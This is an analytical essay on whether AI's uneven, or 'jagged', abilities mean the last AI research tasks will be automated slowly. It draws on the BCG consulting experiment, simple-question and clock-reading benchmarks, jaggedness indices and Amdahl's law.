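# Uneven AI abilities as evidence that the last AI research tasks will be automated slowly

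## Uneven abilities and the argument that the last tasks will fall slowly

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do work that very few people can do, but they still make mistakes on questions that most people answer in a minute. Researchers call this pattern jaggedness, meaning that AI is strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. The term "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment with management consultants and refers to the irregular boundary between the tasks AI can and cannot do.

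AI companies use their own models to automate more and more of AI research. Some people infer from the models' uneven abilities, or jaggedness, that human researchers will still have to do some tasks for years, which will limit the pace of research. Others expect models to become capable of the remaining tasks at about the same time.

Two results from November 2026 show how wide the contrast has become. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge produced the proof with Anthropic's model Claude over months of guided work. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 035* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean community certified that the code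 proves the Riemann hypothesis.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) documents AI failures on easy tasks, using a benchmark of 544 simple questions. One question shows a picture and asks how many coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them (the answer is four). Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Models from several companies get these wrong. The benchmark measures reliability, which means succeeding every time on a task and its close variants rather than at least once, so the questions come in families of four close variants. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was right on 93.4% of single attempts, but it was right on all sixteen attempts (four at each variant) for only 73.7% of the families. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on all sixteen for 92.4% of the families.

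These failures should be discounted somewhat because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model from a panel got wrong in the spring and summer of 2026, so the benchmark exaggerates weak spots by design. People make mistakes too. Individual human raters got 90.8% of the base questions right, which is lower than the single-attempt scores of the best models. But in a larger pool of candidate questions, the raters did best on pictures and worst on mathematical and symbolic puzzles, while models did best on the mathematical questions and worst on the pictures.

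### Jagged compared with whom

People are uneven as well, so the definition needs a baseline. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, take the human population as that baseline. For each task they compute how many human standard deviations the model scores above or below the human average, and cap the result at, say, three in either direction:

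z = (model score − human average) / human standard deviation

Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these z values across tasks, so a model that performs equally well on every task scores zero, whether its overall ability is low or high.

In a worked example with two tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, which gives a jaggedness index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above average, for an index of 0.91. Two tests chosen to illustrate a method are very weak evidence of whether jaggedness in general is shrinking. Gemini 3 Pro is still jagged by this measure, but it beats the average human on both tests. A model's abilities could stay jagged forever and still leave nothing for humans to do, so the timing of automation depends on when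 the lowest relevant ability is good enough.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec described the unevenness of computers' abilities in 1988, before language models. He wrote that computers could easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving in animals, whereas abstract thought is recent, so it feels hard to us even though it isn't intrinsically hard.

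It is unclear how far Moravec's paradox can guide a forecast. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, cautiously claims that how hard a task is for people tells us little, at best, about how hard it will be for AI. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, goes further and argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe and measuring the brightness of an image, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers find neither group interesting, so they discuss the remaining tasks, where those that are hard for people will naturally seem easy for machines, and vice versa.

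That objection applies to some of the newest evidence. Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that seem easy to people but that models fail. Across 19 categories of question, they found a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy, which looks like Moravec's paradox. The result shows that such questions are not hard to find and that many of them involve vision. Because the questions were selected this way, it cannot show how human and machine difficulty relate across tasks in general.

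Narayanan also recalls the history of computer vision, once the standard example of a skill that machines lacked. Object recognition improved sharply around 2012 and 2013 because of deep learning run on graphics processors, though most of the scientific ideas behind deep learning dated from the 1980s. Both sides of the present dispute can find support in this history, since the weakness lasted for decades and then much of it disappeared within a couple of years. Little in the earlier failures indicated when that would happen.

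### Residual tasks and two meanings of "long"

Residual tasks are those that still need humans after AI has automated most of the tasks in a line of work. A long residual tail is a long period in which a few of these tasks remain.

"Long" here refers to how much time the last tasks take to automate, not how many there are. Suppose a laboratory's work divides into 1,000 tasks. The tail would be much longer if one task still needed people in January and took eight years to automate than if 100 tasks still needed people in January and AI could do them all by June.

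Suppose each task has a date on which AI becomes able to take it over. The length of the tail is the time between the date when AI can do most tasks (90% of them, say) and the date when it can do the last one. Even a long list of current failures gives neither date, because it only shows where AI falls short at one point in time. Estimating the length of the tail also requires knowing how fast AI is improving in those weak areas, and that speed may change. If it doubles, the same shortfall in ability lasts half as long.

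### The argument in four premises

With these terms, the case for a slow finish to the automation of AI research comes out as follows.

1. AI abilities are uneven now.
2. The weak spots stay behind in time as models improve, so that they reach the required level years after the strong spots do.
3. AI research contains such weak spots.
4. Researchers cannot skip those tasks, replace them with other work, or buy their way past them.

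If all four hold, humans remain necessary for years after AI has taken over most of the work, and their speed limits the whole.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The argument depends mostly on the second, which does not follow from the first. A model may trail on visual puzzles today because the skill is fundamentally hard for this kind of system, or because developers started working on it eighteen months after they started on mathematics. Current benchmark results would look the same either way. Morris and colleagues believe that jaggedness is likely to last, but they leave measuring it in specific models to future work and acknowledge that it may be temporary.

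There is already some direct evidence on the third premise. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents (models that write and run code on their own) speed up the company's research and where they remain uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. So AI research does have weak spots at present. The argument needs those weak spots to last, and a failure rate from one autumn cannot show whether they will.

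The fourth premise is the one people most often leave unstated. A task that AI does badly holds up research only if the research can't be done without it. Laboratories might drop a step that turns out to matter little, run ten times as many cheap experiments in place of one that takes fine judgement, or move the researchers whom automation has freed onto the remaining tasks. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a possible way around a different obstacle. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, and skilled labor can't remove that delay, but developers may be able to keep improving one already trained model instead of starting afresh each time. Morris and colleagues make a related point about strengths. Earlier work found that engineering is a large bottleneck in machine learning research, so a model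 that is excellent at code but poor at ideas could still help a great deal. How much it helps depends on whether it is good at the tasks that are holding up the research.

### The rival view

The opposing view is that the last tasks will be automated at nearly the same time, so the tail will last only months. Toner describes two versions of this view, and doubts both, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025. In the first, AI systems become "drop-in remote workers" that can do anything a person working remotely can do, so their separate weak spots all stop mattering at once. In the second, AI takes over AI research and then fixes whatever AI is still bad at. Morris and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that a sufficiently advanced system would direct its own learning at its deficits until none remained.

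The second version looks circular, because if the remaining tasks hold up AI research, automated research cannot arrive in time to automate them. I think it is less circular than it looks, because research can speed up without being fully automated. A laboratory in which AI does nine tenths of the work may improve models several times as fast as before, and it can direct that effort at the remaining tenth. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether fixing a weak spot is mostly work that AI already does well, such as building training tasks and running experiments, or mostly work it does badly.

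Toner thinks AI could remain uneven, still overtake people at most or all things in the long run, and be very disruptive in the meantime. In her talk, she calls for attention to the order in which abilities arrive and how much time passes between them.

### What a small remainder does to the pace

The gaps matter because of a possible feedback loop in which better AI does more AI research, which produces better AI. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that would compress years of progress into months or less, and they list hard-to-automate tasks among the frictions that could prevent one. They judge from indirect evidence that such tasks need not prevent it if automation advances quickly enough. They also say data are lacking on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how strongly those tasks would constrain progress.

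In their illustration, the pace of AI progress rises tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if research effort keeps yielding progress at historically estimated rates and nothing else gets in the way. A remaining set of unautomated tasks delays the start of that period, which leaves open how fast research can go in the meantime.

A simple rule gives a first answer. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a process left unaccelerated limits how much the whole can speed up. Let a process take one unit of time. A fraction f of that time goes to work that becomes s times as fast, and the rest, 1 − f, stays as it was. The new total is (1 − f) + f/s, so the overall speedup is

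S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

When s is very large, f/s all but vanishes and S approaches 1/(1 − f).

| Share of time accelerated (f) | Speedup if s = 10 | Speedup if s = 100 | Limit for very large s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

The value of s could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's present computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once models reach expert level at today's running costs. Even with that much labor, a laboratory that still needs people for 10% of the original working time cannot go more than ten times as fast. Cutting that share from 5% to 1% raises the maximum speedup from 20 times to 100 times, so automating the last few percent raises the maximum more than automating any earlier portion of the same size.

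The fractions are shares of time, not of tasks. If AI takes over 99 of 100 tasks and the last one used to fill a tenth of the working week, f is 0.90. The formula also relies on the fourth premise, because it assumes that every part of the process must still be done in the same proportions as before. Laboratories that find a way around a slow task will exceed the limit. Economists' weak-link growth models relax the assumption of fixed proportions by allowing the degree to which slow tasks restrain total output to vary.

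Even if the remaining tasks cap research at ten times its old speed, five years would bring fifty years' worth of research at the old pace, leaving aside that discoveries get harder to make. Someone who expects the last tasks to be automated slowly can therefore still expect very rapid progress in the meantime, though no faster than the cap allows.

Each of the four premises needs different evidence. The consulting experiment bears on the first. Benchmark scores across successive models, workers' ratings of AI output, and time horizons (the length of task a model can complete) bear on the second. So do theories of why abilities are uneven, since weak spots should last about as long as their causes. Trials on AI research tasks test the third premise, and growth models address the fourth.

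## The consulting experiment that named the jagged frontier

The best-known test of whether AI abilities are uneven took place in May and June 2023. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes how 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) did realistic consulting work with or without GPT-4, then the most capable model available. A working paper came out in September 2023, and the journal Organization Science published the final version in 2026.

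In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, co-author Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, compared the jagged frontier to a fortress wall that juts out in some places and folds back in others. Tasks farther from the center are harder, and AI can do those inside the wall. But users can't see the wall. A sonnet and a poem of exactly 50 words may seem about equally hard, but the models of 2023 wrote good sonnets and kept getting the word count wrong.

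The researchers gave 385 of the consultants a product development task that they expected to lie inside the frontier, and gave the other 373 a business case that they expected to lie outside it. Each consultant first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus a prompting overview made up of videos and documents on how to use the tool well. The consultants had reason to try hard, since their results could affect their bonuses.

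The team preregistered the experiment, recording its design, outcome measures and main analyses in advance. The preregistration did not mention a jagged frontier or describe the tasks in detail. The team therefore planned to measure GPT-4's effect on each task, and the jagged frontier is its interpretation of the results.

### The product task

Consultants in this half of the experiment had 90 minutes for an 18-part task, imagining that they worked for a footwear company. They thought up at least ten shoes for a neglected market or sport, picked the best one, divided the shoe market into segments, wrote slogans and a press release, and finally outlined a magazine article about the process. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple prompts for tasks like these.

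The consultants with GPT-4 did better on every measure. On average they completed 12.2% more of the parts and reached the last one 25.1% faster. Business students graded the answers without knowing who had used AI, and they gave the AI groups grades about 32% higher. In his 2023 announcement, Mollick reported this gain as 40%, the figure in the working paper.

The size of the gain depends on who graded the work and what they graded. It was 17% to 19% when GPT-4 did the grading, and 36% to 39% when design students with experience in footwear graded all 18 parts. When design students rated only the creativity of single shoe ideas, it was 12% to 14%. Work done with AI got higher grades in all three cases, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

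### The business case

For the other half, BCG and the researchers based the task on the kind of case the firm uses in job interviews. The consultants had up to an hour to write a note to the chief executive of a fictional retailer with three brands, for men, women and children. The note had to recommend one brand to invest in for revenue growth and suggest ways to improve that brand.

The consultants had financial data in a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet alone seemed to settle the question, but details in the interviews changed what the numbers meant. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when given the instructions, the data and the interview notes.

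Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and the prompting overview. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p is about 0.08), but chance is very unlikely to explain why each did worse than the group without AI.

| | No AI | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with prompting overview |
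|---|---|---|---|
| Product task: average grade (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Product task: share of parts completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Product task: minutes to reach the last part | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Business case: right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Business case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Business case: coherence of the note (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

The last row comes from graders who did not know the right answer and judged only how clear, coherent and persuasive each note was. They gave higher marks to notes written with AI, whether the recommendation was right or wrong. A manager who read the notes without checking the analysis would have preferred the notes from the group that was wrong most often.

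### Similar tasks on opposite sides

Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that tasks of similar difficulty for people can lie on opposite sides of the frontier. The comparison between the two tasks supports this, though less firmly than readers might expect from the random assignment. The designers meant the tasks to be about equally complex, but no consultant did both, and the scoring differed. Graders rated quality on the product task, while the business case had one right answer.

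The business case alone is better evidence. In a single note, GPT-4 made consultants more persuasive and more likely to recommend the wrong brand. They analyzed the company and wrote the note in the same hour, so differences between the participants or the subject matter can't explain the contrast.

The consultants also failed to notice where the frontier was, even though this was their own line of work. They could have ignored GPT-4, and would then presumably have been right about as often as the consultants without it. Mollick calls this failure "falling asleep at the wheel", a phrase from an earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than recruiters with a poorer one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) develops the point into a theory of adoption, in which a model that is very good on average can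 still be hard to use productively if people can't tell where it is reliable.

This matters for AI research because a laboratory can assign researchers to cover the models' weak spots only if it knows where they are. Otherwise, people may have to check a great deal of work that the models did well, which would take more human time than one would expect from the number of failures.

### One model and one hard case

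The experiment is much weaker evidence that the last research tasks will be automated slowly. It tested only one version of GPT-4, from the end of April 2023, so it can't show how fast models were improving where GPT-4 was weak. Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that any given task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out.

The experiment also measured people working with AI, whereas automation depends on what AI can do without them. The 60% and 70.6% are the scores of consultants using GPT-4, not of GPT-4 alone. If GPT-4 tended to pick the wrong brand by itself, many of the consultants who used it and got the case right must have corrected it or steered it to a better answer. A group could therefore do fairly well on a task that the model would fail by itself. It could also do poorly because people stopped paying attention, which wouldn't hold back a better model working alone.

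The researchers chose the business case after several rounds of testing because GPT-4 got it wrong, so the split between eighteen tasks inside the frontier and one outside it doesn't show what share of consulting work GPT-4 could do. According to Mollick, it was difficult to find a task that consultants would reliably get right and the model would get wrong. This hints that such tasks were already uncommon in consulting in 2023, at least among those that fit into an hour. But the argument for a long tail needs only a few tasks that stay hard to automate, and the business case could have been one of them, or the next model could have solved it.

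### Newer models on business cases

Nobody appears to have published the obvious follow-up, which would give the same case to models from 2025 or 2026, with and without consultants. Later experiments on AI at work have mostly addressed other questions. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) studied how AI changes teamwork and the role of expertise. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment by Haslberger and colleagues that gave general knowledge tasks to a near-representative sample of working-age people in the UK.

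*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an update of the consulting experiment, but it tests models alone. Karim Lakhani worked on both. The benchmark has 615 questions from 238 business school cases. A model reads the whole case and writes an open-ended answer, and a second model grades the answer against a checklist drawn from the instructor's solution. The standard score is the share of checklist items that the answer satisfies. A stricter score counts only answers that satisfy every item.

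| Model | Standard score | Every item satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.9% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.0% | 50.9% |

GPT-4 Turbo is a later version of the model that the consultants used, and it came out about two years before GPT-5.4. Models have therefore become much better at this general kind of work. Whether their abilities also became more even depends on which score is used. Older models had struggled with numbers, and by the standard score, models improved more on numerical questions than on the others (29.0 points against 20.8), but by the stricter score they improved less (30.4 against 36.2).

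The results for the newest models in the table give some support to the view that weak spots can lag behind other abilities. Fable 5 is much larger than any model Anthropic had released to the public before, but it does about as well here as Sonnet 4.6. Patel and colleagues provisionally conclude that optimizing a model for software engineering does not necessarily make it better at business analysis. The standard scores might be similar because both models are near the maximum. That explains the stricter scores less well, since half the answers still missed something. However, a checklist can be so demanding that even a good human answer would miss an item.

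The benchmark can't show what would happen with the 2023 case, because its graders check whether an answer contains what the instructor wanted and mostly ignore false statements that the checklist doesn't cover. AA-Briefcase, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, comes closer to measuring the skill that GPT-4 lacked, because it checks whether a model finds requirements hidden across several files and reaches the right conclusions. Fable 5 ranked first, but that doesn't show how often it still misses a hidden requirement.

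### Mollick's assessment in November 2026

Mollick has kept testing new models since the experiment, and his description of their unevenness has changed. In April 2025, he used the term "Jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, meaning that they were superhuman in some areas but so unreliable in others that it often took human expertise to tell which was which (quoted in Willison, 2025).

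By November 2026, Mollick saw the problem differently. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes his early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. He thinks the model "almost" qualifies as AGI, which he defines as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do with a computer. He writes that its jaggedness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" (false statements that a model makes up), and he now finds gaps mainly in taste and judgment.

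One of Mollick's examples is a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941, with 6,000 pages of reading. Mollick asked the model to recreate it in a fun way that would teach people about poetry. It built a website covering the 35 major works on Auden's list and annotated the poems with what Auden had written about them elsewhere. Mollick thinks this would have taken people months, and he found no major errors when he checked it himself and with other AI models.

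The first version, however, was accurate but dull, a fifteen-week course with tests. When Mollick complained, the model made a childish game about ringing bells. Later, when asked why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered, it gave confident readings that ignored Auden's own views. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but it found none of them on its own. Mollick isn't sure how much of this was due to the model's weakness and how much to a difference in taste or his own failure to say what he wanted.

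This report comes from one experienced user, who chose the tasks and judged the results himself, with no comparison group. He also dismisses simple errors too quickly, at least those involving pictures. The same model still fails some of the easy questions that Kelly and colleagues collected.

If Mollick is right about taste, the remaining human work may take very little time. His part in the Auden project was to look at the result, say what was wrong with it and wait a few minutes. By Amdahl's law, a person who does so small a share of the work hardly slows it down, as long as someone is available when a result needs review. People would slow research more if finding what is wrong with a result took weeks of thought or another experiment. Mollick doesn't forecast when the model will be able to detect such problems itself. Downes (2026) quotes him wondering in the post, "a bit anxiously",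 how long the phase of Jagged AGI will last.

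## Benchmark tests of whether the weak spots are filling in

The length of the Jagged AGI phase depends partly on whether models improve faster at their weak tasks than at their strong ones. Mollick's own projects are too few to show whether they do. Benchmarks offer better evidence because researchers can give the same questions to successive models. But the scores also depend on how the benchmark's makers chose the questions and how much room the scoring leaves for high-scoring models to improve.

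### Easy questions, sixteen times over

Humanity's First Exam, the benchmark of simple questions by Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compares 18 current models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the single-attempt score is c/6. The strict score is the chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all right:

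strict score = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so C(6, 4) is 15. A model that gets a question right five times out of six has a single-attempt score of 83% but a strict score of 33% (5/15). The family score is the product of the strict scores for the family's four variants, so one wrong answer among the model's 24 cuts it from 100% to 33%.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but their family scores averaged 85.8%. On every family, each of these models succeeded at least once in sixteen attempts. Kelly and colleagues measure unreliability as the gap between the rate of succeeding at least once in sixteen attempts and the family score. This gap ranges from 7.6 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model.

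Some of this gap arises because even a low error rate adds up over sixteen attempts. If every attempt failed independently at the model's average rate, the family score would be the single-attempt score raised to the sixteenth power. Kelly and colleagues' closer comparison treats the four questions in a family as independent but allows attempts at the same question to succeed or fail together.

| Model | Single attempt | Expected if all 16 attempts were independent | Expected if only the 4 questions were independent | Measured family score |
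|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70.1% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 48.7% | 77.4% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 33.5% | 70.1% | 73.7% |

The measured scores are only slightly higher than they would be if the four questions in a family were independent. This means that errors are tied to particular questions rather than to whole families. A model may misread one picture every time and still read three very similar pictures correctly. Among the twelve best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on just one question. A model that lacked a skill altogether, such as counting overlapping objects, would get all four questions wrong in families that test it.

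Models from different companies also tend to fail the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 on that variant, and 11 on the other three combined. Asking a second company's model to check the work would therefore catch fewer of these errors than it would if the models failed on different questions.

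About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, mostly by misjudging a position, direction or path or by miscounting objects. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the errors, so the shares are approximate, although a second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. In 40% of the cases, the model's answer was close, either off by one or wrong in a single element.

### Changes between September and November 2026

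The results also show how fast the weak areas are improving. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a top model at the start of September and a successor in November. The researchers used seven other models to find questions that models fail, although they also used answers from models they evaluated to check the questions and choose which variants to drop. Kelly and colleagues published the benchmark on November 24, after all four models had come out, so the companies could not have trained them on the published questions.

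| Family score | Mathematics and algorithms | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 92.5% | 88.9% | 84.0% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | 70.8% | 81.5% | 33.4% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |

The gap between mathematics and vision roughly halved for both companies in under three months, from 18.6 points to 8.1 for OpenAI and from 40.3 to 20.9 for Anthropic. The vision category has only 51 families, so individual scores could be off by about ten points, but Anthropic's gain is too large to be noise.

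I think this is the best benchmark evidence that weak spots are filling in, but it depends on how one measures the gap. Between the two OpenAI models, the share of families failed fell by 77% in mathematics and by 62% in vision. By that measure, mathematics, the stronger area, improved faster, and it gained few points only because it had few left to gain.

### The jaggedness index and score ceilings

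The same problem affects the jaggedness index proposed by Morris and colleagues. They convert each of a model's scores to the number of human standard deviations above or below the human average, then take the standard deviation of the converted scores. Their example uses the AIME, a 15-question American mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. On the AIME, the human average is 6.24 and the standard deviation is 3.5. On the puzzles, the average is 64.2% and the standard deviation is 22.8 points.

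With only two tests, the index is half the gap between the two converted scores. It fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, which Morris and colleagues interpret as a sign that Gemini's abilities are becoming more even.

But a model that gets everything right would have converted scores of (15 − 6.24)/3.5 = 2.50 in mathematics and (100 − 64.2)/22.8 = 1.57 on the puzzles, which gives an index of 0.47.

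| | AIME score | Converted | ARC-AGI-1 score | Converted | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Perfect scorer | 15 | 2.50 | 100% | 1.57 | 0.47 |

Any model that improves enough will end up with perfect scores on both tests and an index of 0.47, however uneven its other abilities are. The index for perfect scores isn't zero because human scores are more spread out on the puzzles than in the mathematics competition, relative to the gap between the average and a perfect score. Gemini 2.5 Pro had room to gain only 0.51 standard deviations in mathematics but 2.59 on the puzzles, so general improvement would have lowered the index even if the model's underlying abilities had stayed just as uneven.

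Leading models have nearly reached this point. ARC Prize, the organization behind the puzzles, lists ten results of exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 between June and November 2026. A model with that score and a perfect AIME result would have an index of 0.50, so the two tests no longer distinguish the leading models.

The cap on converted scores also affects how even a model appears. With a cap of three, a model that was eight standard deviations above the human average in one skill and three above it in another would count as perfectly even. This is reasonable for finding out where people are still better, since strengths far above the human level don't affect that, but misleading for finding out whether AI's own abilities are becoming more even.

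One remedy is to combine many tests of different difficulty on one scale, as the research group Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the index's mathematics version but 164 on its software engineering version, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. On the overall index, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released eight weeks earlier, scored 162.

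If the versions share a scale, GPT-6 Astra's six-point lag in software corresponds to about three months of progress at the recent pace of four points in eight weeks. Two models are a very weak basis for a trend, so the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or more. But the argument that the last research tasks will be automated slowly depends on estimates of how long such lags will last, and an index of jaggedness alone can't provide them.

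### Ten abilities, with memory the weakest

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader range of abilities. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It breaks this definition into ten abilities, such as reasoning, memory and perception, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Each ability is scored with tests adapted from human psychology and counts for 10% of the total.

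On this scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but their abilities remained uneven. The weakest was long-term memory storage, which course slides from Rose-Hulman (2026) define as the ability to stably acquire, consolidate and store new information from recent experience. Mollick wrote at the end of 2025, in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, that reading, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning were improving rapidly while memory had hardly improved.

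The total can hide such a gap because the ten abilities are weighted equally. A model with no long-term memory could still score 90%. If a job requires the ability on which a model scores lowest, that score may matter more than the total for predicting when AI can take over the job.

In August 2026, the paper's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published a full profile of a later model. It is therefore unclear how much the memory gap has narrowed.

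Newer benchmarks mostly test whether models can get around the gap by writing things down. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model practices a task five times with a simulated robot, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested on ten new scenes. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, models draw floor plans of 50 apartments from about 20 photographs each, keeping the same notepad from one apartment to the next. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as the human score, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

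The floor-plan result is notable because the task combines two known weak spots, spatial reasoning and memory. It doesn't show how much the notepad helped, and 50 apartments are a much smaller test of memory than a year on a research project. A researcher who joins a laboratory learns which colleagues to ask and which old results to distrust, and may never write any of it down. These benchmarks leave open whether notes can replace that kind of learning.

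AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* sorts the advances that might close such gaps into three sizes: ordinary engineering, breakthroughs comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024, and changes as large as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Past scores are a fair guide to the pace of ordinary engineering but a poor guide to when a breakthrough will come.

### Mathematics and clocks

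Mathematics was once a weak spot for AI and is now a strength. Morris and colleagues recall that GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model as of 2020, was strong at complex language tasks but unreliable at simple arithmetic. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Google's systems scored 28 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, enough for a silver medal, and 35 points in 2025, enough for gold. In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

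AI went from unreliable arithmetic to an Olympiad gold medal in about five years, and to the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis about a year later. Someone looking at GPT-3's arithmetic in 2020 might well have listed mathematics among the last tasks AI would master. Mollick thinks AI improved quickly at mathematics because the subject had become an obvious barrier, so AI companies concentrated on it.

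Reading analog clocks has remained a weak spot for AI much longer than you would expect from how easily people do it. Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025 with 180 clock faces. Illingworth (2026) recounts in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* that people read 89.1% of them correctly, while the best of eleven models read 13.3%. The median error was three minutes for people and an hour for the best model.

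| When | Best model's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, September 2025 | 13.3% | 89.1% |
| Early update of the leaderboard | 39.4% | 90.7% |
| AI Index Report 2026 | 50.1% | – |
| September 2026 | 66.7% | 90.7% |

Over that year, the gap between people and the best model shrank from 76 points to 24. Small differences in the table mean little, because Safar expanded and reran the benchmark. For example, the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leader at launch, rose from 13.3% to 18.9% in the early update. The September 2026 leader was GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, so its score doesn't show what the GPT-6 models can do. Still, a year after the launch, models with superhuman mathematical ability misread about one clock in three.

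Models misread clocks for several known reasons. According to *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, they read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip touches the labels, but do much worse when it stops short of them. The hour hand usually stops well inside the ring of numerals, so a model has to extend the line in its representation of the picture. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that many models tend to answer "10:10" whatever the clock shows, probably because so many watch advertisements show that time. Image generators also tend to draw clocks set to 10:10. *It's Always 10:10* (2026) reports that reference images overcome this bias, while prompts only weaken it.

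Illingworth argues that clock reading improved because Safar turned it into a benchmark. Each clock has a right answer, and developers can generate as many labeled examples as they like. That is plausible, but vision also improved on Kelly and colleagues' unpublished questions, so better scores on clocks may partly reflect better vision in general. The number of weak spots matters much more for how quickly the last research tasks are automated if each one needs its own benchmark and training data than if they improve together.

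### What scale has changed

Developers have improved language models in two main ways, and each has affected the models' pattern of strengths and weaknesses differently. Scaling means making models larger and training them on more data. Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks whose results a computer can check, to teach a model to work through a problem at length before answering.

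With GPT-3, scale alone raised and evened out performance on a wide range of language tasks but left arithmetic behind, making that gap more conspicuous. Morris and colleagues suggest that more or different training data may even out a model's abilities further, but they don't test this.

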